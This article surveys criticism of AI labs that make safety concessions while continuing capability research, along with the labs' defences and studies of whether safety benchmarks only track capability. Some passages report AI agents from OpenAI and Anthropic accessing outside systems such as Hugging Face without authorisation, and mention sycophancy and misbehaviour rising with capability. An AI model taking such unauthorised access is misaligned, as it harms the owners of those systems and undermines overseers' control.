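# Criticism of AI labs that make safety concessions and continue capability research

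## What AI labs have conceded on safety and what they have continued

Frontier labs are the few companies that train the world's most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, one or more of these labs have published safety policies, promised resources for safety work, admitted outside assessors, withheld models from the public and, in 2026, delayed some training. The labs have continued to build more capable models throughout this period.

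Critics of labs that make safety concessions while continuing capability research say the concessions are too small or too hard to check, or that they mainly make dangerous work look acceptable. Defenders reply that a careful lab at the frontier lowers the risk for everyone, and that a lab that stopped would lose its lead to a less careful one. Anthropic has long defended itself this way. In a passage that Lawfare reprints, the company calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet".

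### Capability research and safety research

Capability research aims to make AI models able to do more, such as write longer programs, prove harder theorems, or work for hours without help. Safety research aims to make them behave as their makers intend and resist misuse. The two are easy to tell apart in principle, but often not inside a lab, because of how labs make models.

The work starts with pre-training, usually the largest stage. Computers repeatedly adjust the model to better predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and it gains general knowledge and skill as a result. Later, in reinforcement learning, the lab sets the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Labs use this method to improve a model's coding, and also to make it follow instructions and refuse requests for help with weapons. A model that reliably does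 what its user asked is safer, but it is also a better product and a more useful research assistant, so the same training run can count as safety work or capability work.

Research into the dangers of AI is also hard to separate from capability research. In TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the nature of the risks "an empirical question", one that a lab can answer only by building powerful systems and studying them. On that reasoning, training a stronger model is a step in safety research. Perhaps it is, but it's hard to think of a capability advance that the argument would rule out. And when a lab promises to restrict capability work but exempts safety work, someone has to decide which is which. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic's announcements of late 2026, points out that the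 company decides this itself.

Much of the argument is now about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models. Amodei describes it as a spectrum, in a passage that *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes. The spectrum runs from models writing code to filter data, which labs have had them do for years, to models building their own successors with no human involvement. Amodei thinks that AI cannot yet do the latter but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to let it.

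METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks of 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) as the cause, and its best guess was that AI's help with the research explained much of the gain. Tech Trenches gives the estimate's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and METR warned that the speed-up might not extend beyond well-specified tasks. The estimate is still the best outside evidence that Anthropic's capability progress accelerated while the company was making safety concessions.

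### Five kinds of concession

Under a conditional policy, a lab must have a matching protection in place before it goes ahead with a model that can do some dangerous thing. Anthropic published the best-known example, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023. According to TIME, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended such "if-then commitments" as early versions that companies could try out, find fault with and improve, though he granted that many were vague and thinly justified.

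These policies restrict crossing a threshold but allow work below it to continue. They also leave much of a lab's internal work unrestricted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the industry had designed the policies mainly around the deployment of finished models and now needed tools for the development stage too, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. Anthropic's policy once committed the company to slow or stop on its own, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 in February 2026.

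Some concessions set aside staff or computing power for safety or security. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). In 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to put engineers on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Such pledges limit the share of resources that goes to capability work, but the total can still grow. Because the 2023 pledge covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured, the promised amount becomes a smaller share of the company's total as it buys more.

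In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, of things the company has continued to do. It includes deals for $500 billion in compute, an in-house chip team and heavy internal spending on speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Amodei answered with a list of his own, which included delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biology requests very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making those choices.

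On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk teams, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. Outsiders who examine a lab's models and practices with this kind of access are usually called embedded evaluators. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. No other group has these terms. In the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside access, evaluators such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio do narrower reviews and need the company's approval before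 they publish.

Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the labs have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. But even full access only limits what a lab can keep secret, and nothing in the reported terms lets an evaluator halt a training run. For example, the public learned from METR's estimate of the doubled pace, which came from a separate, earlier arrangement, that Anthropic was moving faster than its August risk report had suggested. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and the publication did not oblige the company to slow down.

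Limits on release keep a finished model away from some or all customers. In 2022, Anthropic held back the first Claude for more safety testing, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Anthropic limited release again in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, which had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Zvi's *AI #163* describes how the company gave the model to cybersecurity firms so that they could patch the holes first. Such limits protect the public from misuse by outsiders, but the lab can still study the model, use it and train the next one.

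That gap became much more important in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) from both OpenAI and Anthropic accessed outside systems without authorisation. One of those systems belonged to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents gained this access during testing, before any release, so a rule about releases could not have prevented it.

Training delays, which restrict capability research directly, followed within weeks. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy and put its largest planned run on hold, but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, as EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* noted. It delayed training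 again in September after another security failure. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to an Associated Press story on WPXI's website. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

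The labs kept releasing new models. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Zvi listed the recent ones in *AI #195*: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI, and two from Google.

| Date | Lab | Concession | What continued | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | A fifth of compute secured so far, for alignment research | Capability work on the rest and on later purchases | OpenAI's announcement |
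| September 2023 | Anthropic | RSP: no release above set capability levels without safeguards | Claude 3, by some measures the strongest public model in March 2024 | TIME |
| By mid-2024 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Similar conditional policies | Training and release of new models | TIME |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos kept from the public | Other Claude models, with Opus 4.7 in use by May | Zvi; Tech Trenches |
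| August 2026 | OpenAI | Two-week halt to some reinforcement learning; largest run on hold | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | EdexLive |
| 2026, after the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI | A quarter of production engineering projects paused for security work | The other three quarters | Business Today |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Promise to admit embedded evaluators | Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Anthropic's promise | Zvi; Tech Trenches |
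| September 2026 | OpenAI | Delay in training its most powerful models | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, out by 19 November | Lotz; Zvi |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Employee-level access for six METR staff | All training; architecture details stay closed | CNA |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Next pre-training run put off from November to January or later | Other research; Fable 5.2 on sale since 9 November | WPXI; Tech Trenches |
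| November 2026 | Anthropic | 14-day waiting period for new frontier models | Safety, alignment and security work with the new model | Tech Trenches |

### Critics and defenders

Much of the criticism comes from people who, like the labs, believe advanced AI could be catastrophic. Many of them write on LessWrong, a web forum where AI safety has been a main subject for well over a decade, or on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site for people who try to use evidence to choose good causes. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how quickly AI will advance.

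Other critics have protested in person. Nearly 200 people, including members of Pause AI and QuitGPT, rallied outside Anthropic in March 2026 under the banner of Stop the AI Race, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. On 2 December, Pho (2026) reported from the same address in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike.

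Criticism from former staff carries particular weight because they have seen the work. Jacob Coxon, a pre-training researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 before his stock options vested. Kim recounts in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that drew more than 100 million views. Academics have made the more technical criticism that some tests labs present as measures of safety mostly track general capability.

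Rival firms and investors tend to suspect the labs' motives for wanting to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official and a prominent voice in Silicon Valley, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their talk of pacing was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that shut out competitors. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his challenge and also reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

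Those lab leaders are the most visible defenders of continuing capability research. Most of them will go no further than slowing down, and Altman has said that by pacing he does not mean stopping. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he and Brockman published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Some of the labs' own safety researchers defend this approach too. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions to METR's report, arguing that the missing details could show others how to go faster.

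In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures from staff at frontier AI companies, warned that AI capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing development. Zvi observes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the statement did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

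### Three complaints that need different answers

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found readings of Amodei's September essay ranging from "marketing ploy" to a demand that the technology stop altogether. Critics at opposite ends of that range make different claims, though they can sound alike when they attack the same announcement.

Some say the concession is too small. Lifland calls Amodei's November plan a step in the right direction but wants it to go further, starting with a longer waiting period. Amodei maintains that the six-week wait is substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A longer wait would narrow their disagreement, which is very wide, since Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown.

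Another complaint is that the lab will not keep the concession, or that nobody could tell if it did. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot verify the six-week delay because they never saw the original start date and will not see the new one, and that Anthropic alone judges when its safety work is good enough to proceed. The blogger acknowledges some evidence on the other side. Anthropic had already disclosed a pre-training delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Doubling the delay would not address this criticism, but records that outsiders can inspect would help, as would a law.

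Some critics think no such lab should exist. Guido Reichstadter, who went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic, told Futurism that the companies have no right to do what they are doing. The blogger Scott Alexander, who argues against this position, calls it SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, under which a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects its rivals to race on, and its worried employees should quit whether they work on capability or safety. Alexander favours a global pause, but he objects to SURA because, if that pause never comes, the world will need some companies at the frontier that care about safety, and their worried employees would already have left.

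Evaluators, waiting periods and a six-week delay do not address the objection that a lab should not be building frontier AI at all. Amodei (2026) responds to that objection directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to find that out in time. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a less absolute proposal than SURA, in which a lab announces that it has stopped capability research, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows.

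One person can hold all of these complaints. Zvi calls Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", says the promise of employee-like access has not entirely survived, and thinks people who are building something that might kill everyone should probably stop. But he needs separate evidence for each complaint. Proof that Anthropic kept its six-week promise to the day would refute a charge of bad faith without settling the dispute over the size of the delay.

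## The charge that safety work lends legitimacy to capability research

Some critics argue that a lab's safety promises can do harm even if the lab keeps them all, because they help make the rest of its work look acceptable. In 2022 Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would work on fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace would work on fossil fuel safety, and they would all go to the same parties. He thought AI safety already worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest capability companies, and people worried about AI had helped found both labs and Anthropic.

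Alexander nonetheless thought the case for breaking with the labs was slim. A campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt the ones capable of shame and let companies that cared less, like Facebook, take the lead. The labs paid for safety teams that did good work on the newest models. Hostility might also turn ordinary AI researchers against the safety field, which needed to recruit them. And friendly companies might agree to stopgaps, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. He described the choice as one between OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook building it in 2044. He made up those dates, and he admitted that a choice between 2030 and 2060 might lead to a different answer, since thirty more years of research could transform the safety field.

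He returned to the oil company comparison in 2023, when OpenAI published its plans for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). He compared OpenAI's post to a statement from ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. An environmentalist would be pleased to read it but would still wonder why the company wasn't cutting back now. OpenAI had shown its draft to Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, both prominent in AI safety, so safety and capability researchers really were as close as the comparison suggests.

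Closeness alone doesn't prove harm. Critics must also show that a reputation for safety brings a lab staff and money, and makes working there respectable among people who fear AI. They must then show that those people, and the politicians who listen to them, press less hard for regulation as a result, so that the technology arrives sooner than it otherwise would.

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at a training programme called AI Safety Camp, has made most of this argument. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, he gives four reasons why a safety researcher who joins DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic should expect to do harm. He thinks methods for containing AI cannot catch up with the growing complexity of the models, and that safety findings help labs build better products and give capability researchers ideas. He also argues that competition lets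 managers move safety staff onto work they never signed up for, and that a lab that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealists, lobby politicians and win customers. In September 2025 he added a long history of Anthropic's leading researchers, whom he called "moderate accelerationists". He says openly that it argues for one side.

### Money and recruits

The claim about money is well supported for the labs' early years. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two billionaires who fund AI safety, invested in Anthropic's first round, and Sam Bankman-Fried put $500 million into the second about a year later. Alexander thought that most of the $580 million raised in that second round came from people convinced by Anthropic's safety pitch. OpenAI had earlier received a $30 million grant on Karnofsky's advice, and Ellen argues that this kept it running after Elon Musk, its biggest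 backer, left.

A reputation for safety may have got OpenAI and Anthropic started, but it can't explain much of the money they raise now. Later investors were drawn by capability. In Ellen's own account of Microsoft's first $1 billion for OpenAI, which he takes from the journalist Karen Hao's book, Bill Gates held out until researchers showed him an enlarged version of GPT-2 in April 2019. Gates wanted a model that could digest books and help with research. When Anthropic sought investors outside the safety community in 2023, it promised them a model ten times more capable than the best then available, in a pitch that was leaked. Amazon has since invested $8 billion in the company.

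This legitimacy may still matter for hiring. Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, because its job board listed posts at AI labs for product engineers, prompt engineers and IT support. The board described its listings as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. The nonprofit removed one listing and defended the rest, saying that for some readers a lab job could be the best career step even outside safety. So a respected adviser sends idealistic people to the labs, including to jobs outside safety. It is unclear how many go. A poster on the Effective Altruism Forum was appalled at constantly meeting capability researchers at the community's events, but admitted to not having a good idea of how many of the labs' recruits came from there.

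One reply to Ellen accepts that this happens and welcomes it. The commenter argued that if a worried person turns down the job, someone less worried will take it and do it about as well. The commenter also argued that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so every worried employee pulls the lab a little towards caution. The commenter thought this applied even to capability jobs, perhaps more strongly, since colleagues will find it harder to dismiss an engineer who talks about catastrophe than a safety specialist who does. Ellen answered that he did not know of any researcher who had blown the whistle on a lab.

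The events of 2026 support part of that reply. Jacob Coxon and the lab employees who signed the July statement on pacing all spoke out in public. But Coxon did so as he was leaving, and the labs endorsed the statement and kept training. Worried staff have been useful as public witnesses, but it is much less clear that they have changed what their employers build.

### Regulation

Ellen's evidence on regulation begins with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Anthropic then promoted the idea to officials in the United States and Britain, and the British government asked leading companies to set out their own policies before that autumn's AI Safety Summit. Ellen thinks industry's own rules ended up taking the place of the stricter, well-established engineering standards that should have been used. Christiano, by contrast, wrote at the time that voluntary policies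 were no substitute for regulation but made effective regulation more likely, and that he would have had serious reservations if he thought otherwise.

The fight over California's 2024 bill SB 1047 is a better test because Anthropic took a position on specific provisions. The bill would have required developers of the largest future models to take reasonable care against critical harms. Anthropic declined to support it as written, objecting to letting the state sue before any harm had occurred and arguing that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. After legislators amended it, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in cautious support, but Newsom vetoed the bill.

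Ellen reads this as a safety-branded company helping to weaken a safety law, and Anthropic did ask for a weaker law. But he also reports that the bill's supporters saw Amodei's letter as one of the most important developments in its favour. If Anthropic's reputation gave weight to its objections, it must also have given weight to its support, which the governor ignored. Companies not known for safety also lobby against regulation. Ellen documents Anthropic's lobbying but doesn't show that its reputation weakened the bill, which would take evidence such as a legislator dropping a provision because a trusted lab disliked it.

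Many people who fear AI do treat the labs gently. In 2026 one writer on LessWrong was still complaining that its members asked the labs polite questions about their reports, when scientists had been far harsher to He Jiankui, who edited the genes of human embryos. But this politeness did not stop people from demanding strong laws. By then members of Congress were drafting an "AI Kill Switch Act" and a bill to ban superintelligence outright.

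### Whether safety-minded people sped up the technology

Ellen is most convincing when he describes what Anthropic's founders did before they founded it. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published a way of training AI in which people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Amodei wanted to try this on language models good enough to hold a real conversation about human values, but OpenAI's first GPT was too weak for that. So he worked with Alec Radford, who had built it, and safety researchers trained larger and larger versions.

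In 2020 several of Anthropic's future founders published the scaling laws, which relate a language model's performance to its size, training data and the computing power used to train it. Amodei then insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3, although some colleagues wanted to go more gradually. He argued that OpenAI should get far ahead and then hold back the release while it made the model safe. OpenAI soon offered GPT-3 commercially, and researchers at Google, Meta and the big Chinese companies began asking for similar resources.

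Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. The best support is that Google, which invented the underlying architecture, would not back a plan for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened it. But Hao describes others at OpenAI who also wanted to scale up, including Altman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, so OpenAI might well have built something like GPT-3 without Amodei. Christiano has also argued that slower progress in those years would have left more unused computing power for a sudden jump later. Ellen replies that chipmakers produce more chips because AI companies demand them, so the spare hardware would not have built up in the same way.

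But even if Ellen is right about the years, this history doesn't show that safety work lent legitimacy to capability research. People who feared AI built more powerful AI because they thought it would help them make AI safe, which didn't require anyone to be fooled by a reassuring brand. That is arguably worse for the safety field, but it is a different mechanism, and it depends on how closely safety and capability research are connected.

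### Research that serves both purposes

The obvious example is training on human preferences, which made language models both safer and easier to sell. Another is debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a judge can find the truth more easily. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that debate also made image classification more accurate when an OpenAI team tested it in 2018. The post argues that such overlap is to be expected if alignment means getting a system to do what its user intends. The user of a chess program intends to win, so a program that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned.

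Richard Ngo (2024) concluded in *Defining alignment research* that the distinction between alignment research and capability research is confused, and that the two words describe AI systems better than they describe research. One respondent agreed that much of the work inevitably serves both purposes but kept the distinction. The respondent argued that some approaches are enough to make AI more capable but unlikely ever to be enough to align it, and that these are clearly worse to pursue.

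Researchers often defend work of this kind by saying that it advances alignment more than capability. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* pointed out that most of the ways the work could help alignment lie in the future, so researchers can reach whatever conclusion they like, and most people would like to conclude that their own job does good.

### What safety benchmarks measure

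In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace this sort of argument with measurement. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They used "safetywashing" to mean passing off work as safety research when it does no more for safety than for anything else. They asked whether a model's score on a safety benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) measured anything beyond the model's capability.

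The researchers took 26 chat models and a dozen capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on one scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, in a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the benchmarks, *PC₁*, under which the models differed most. Multiplying the two, *B · PC₁*, gave each model a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between chat models.

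Next they adjusted the scoring of every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and compared each benchmark's ranking of the models with their ranking by capability score. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings match exactly, zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average, and the team counted anything below 40% as low.

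| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of a kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions; used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
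| GCG attacks | Resists computer-generated prompts that try to defeat its safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' capability. A lab could raise those scores just by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety. On some of the other benchmarks, more capable models did worse.

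Measures of calibration show how easily this can happen by accident. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. The Brier score is a common measure of this, and lower is better. It is the sum of two terms:

E[(*p* − *c*)²] + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Here *c* is the model's confidence, *p* is how often it is right at that confidence, and E means the average. Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But the second term is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.0475 for the stronger one, which makes the stronger model look about five times better calibrated. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When they used only the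 square root of the first term, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

A property can correlate highly with capability and still be valuable. It is good news if models get more truthful as they get more capable, and the team advised safety researchers to work on problems that scale won't solve. The correlation may also be confounded, since the labs that can afford the largest models can also afford the most safety training. The team partly addressed this by testing models that had only been pre-trained, and TruthfulQA still had a 69.7% correlation with capability.

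"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" blames safetywashing on public relations, on researchers who write grant applications to suit funders, and on a habit of calling anything a safety team produces safety research. The paper's numbers can't establish motives, but it does give an example of safetywashing. Half of a bias benchmark called BBQ consists of questions with clear answers, which its creators included only for comparison. Scores on that half mostly track capability, but Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety result.

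The models in that paper are now very old, so it matters whether the result still holds. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. BBQ's accuracy score still tracked the models' reasoning ability more closely than it tracked other measures of bias, and it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. They also compared safety benchmarks that share a label, which the 2024 team had not done, and found that these often ranked models quite differently, perhaps because their creators meant different things by the same word. A lab that wants a flattering safety score could therefore choose the benchmarks that rank its models highest.

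It can also choose the statistic. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied tests for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. When they scored models on both safe and unsafe records, the results had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test. When they counted only how often a model recognised safe records as safe, the correlation was 0.16. On R-Judge's official measure, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models. The study is small and exploratory, and it also gives reason for caution about the 2024 paper, because the correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, and a couple of dozen models is still a small sample.

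Newer tests of what models choose to do, rather than what they know, give little reason to think that more capable models are safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to use dangerous capabilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safe behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several benchmark creators reported more misbehaviour in more capable models, though nobody had independently checked those reports. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), training aimed specifically at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than general gains in capability would predict.

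Ellen is wrong if he means that safety research inside a lab is always capability research under another name, because some of it is separate and works. The critics have a stronger case when they say that a lab's safety scores prove little. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail and ignore how bad a failure would be. Labs could clearly mislead people with such scores, but none of these studies tested whether the scores have ever changed a regulator's mind.

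### Whether the price is worth paying

Some defenders concede that safety work helps the labs a little but say it is still worth doing. One commenter, replying to critics of Anthropic, wrote that the world spends more than $600 billion a year on AI, a figure he took from Ellen, and less than $0.2 billion on AI safety. He argued that doubling safety spending would therefore be far easier than cutting capability spending even slightly, and that anyone who works on alignment at all should sleep peacefully.

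By these figures, spending on capability is at least 3,000 times spending on safety, but that ratio also supports an objection to his argument. If safety work made AI respectable enough to raise total spending by one part in 3,000, the increase would be as large as the entire safety budget. He could plausibly answer that a dollar does far more good in a tiny field than in a huge one, but nobody has measured either effect. He also granted that his argument weakens if the real hope is a ban on AI development, though he thought a ban very unlikely. He wasn't completely sure that Anthropic does more good than harm.

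Ngo objected to this line of criticism while working at OpenAI, which he disclosed. He worried that activists would oppose the most productive safety research because it let labs look responsible, and he likened them to environmentalists who oppose carbon capture because it might make people feel better without solving the real problem. His use of the fossil-fuel comparison is fair, but it only supports safety research that works. Carbon capture is worth having if it removes carbon, regardless of who advertises it, and the benchmark studies suggest that much of what is advertised as AI safety does little to make AI safer.

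Others have counted people instead of money. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread about capability researchers, the poster said Ngo considered one safety researcher for every five capability researchers a good trade. Part of the reasoning was that capability jobs teach skills that people can later use for safety. The poster asked how many people ever switched to safety and doubted that most did. Four years later, a commenter who had defended the lenient view wrote that the poster had been "significantly closer to the correct position". He added that they should both have started by asking whether anyone could distinguish the two kinds of research well enough to know whom to ostracise.

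## The defence that a careful lab should stay at the frontier

A good argument for doing safety research inside a lab doesn't justify the lab's capability research. Anthropic does a great deal of both, and it justifies the capability research with three claims: safety researchers need the most capable models to do their work, a leading lab can get its rivals to match its standards, and if a careful lab stopped, its rivals would carry on with less care.

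People often make these claims together, but each could be true without the others. If safety researchers need frontier models, a lab could train and study them without selling them. If rivals copy good examples, a lab might be able to set one from slightly behind the frontier. If rivals are determined to carry on, that is a reason for a lab to stay only if it is more careful than they are and has a fair chance of leading.

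### Why safety researchers want frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest version of the argument from research. The company wrote that its most serious worries might only arise in models close to human ability, and that nobody could make much progress on them without such models. Some safety methods work only on large models, including debate and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's way of training a model to follow a written set of principles. Researchers also need to know how a method's effects change as models grow, because they are worried about future models. Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them could produce compelling evidence of the danger.

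In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei argued that a company can test a model in advance but doesn't truly know what the model can do until a million people are using it. On that view, a safety-minded lab has to release frontier models as well as train them.

The events of 2026 support the argument that some safety research requires advanced models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together as a swarm, and researchers who had only the models of 2022 could only have speculated about that behaviour.

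The argument, though, shows that safety researchers need access to frontier models, not that they have to work for the company that builds them. In November OpenAI agreed that six people from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, would work inside the company for four months and examine unreleased models and training data. A defender can answer that outsiders depend on a lab's permission, and that somebody still has to build the models. Anthropic's 2023 essay gave a more practical answer. It said that doing the research isn't enough, and that someone also has to run an organisation that knows how to put new safety methods into real systems quickly.

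Anthropic's latest delay also suggests that plenty of safety work doesn't need a new model. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to alignment, security and monitoring while it delays its next pre-training run, and more than 100 others will follow. They can work on the existing models. Researchers may eventually learn all they can from those models, but Anthropic would have to show that this has happened before it could use the research argument to justify the next one.

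Like Amodei's claim that the risks are an empirical question, this argument rules out very little capability research. *The Checklist*, a plan for Anthropic's safety work, says that this work depends on access to frontier technology, and that a shortage of computing power, a botched pre-training run, or missing "a bunch of smaller improvements to our methods" could threaten that access.

Anthropic said in 2023 what would change its mind. It described a range of possibilities, from AI that existing methods can make safe to AI that nobody can ever control. If the evidence pointed towards uncontrollable AI, the company said it would warn others and help direct the world's efforts towards preventing dangerous AI. But it warned that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, and that signs of danger might appear suddenly and be hard to spot. A lab that relies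 on frontier models to reveal the danger could therefore learn of it too late.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's influence on its rivals a "race to the top". In his November essay, he explains that he means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then letting market forces push other companies to adopt it, not building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some good practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

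Amodei's hiring story partly answers an early complaint. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objected that the company hadn't explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work, or why its own founders, funders and staff would resist the incentive to go faster. The story addresses the question about other labs but not the one about Anthropic's own incentives, and Amodei is its only source.

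Rivals' public commitments are a better test. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies all followed within a few months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, but the British government had also asked for such policies. Anthropic's example probably shaped what the companies wrote, though it's hard to tell how much it added. Anthropic later weakened its policy under competitive pressure.

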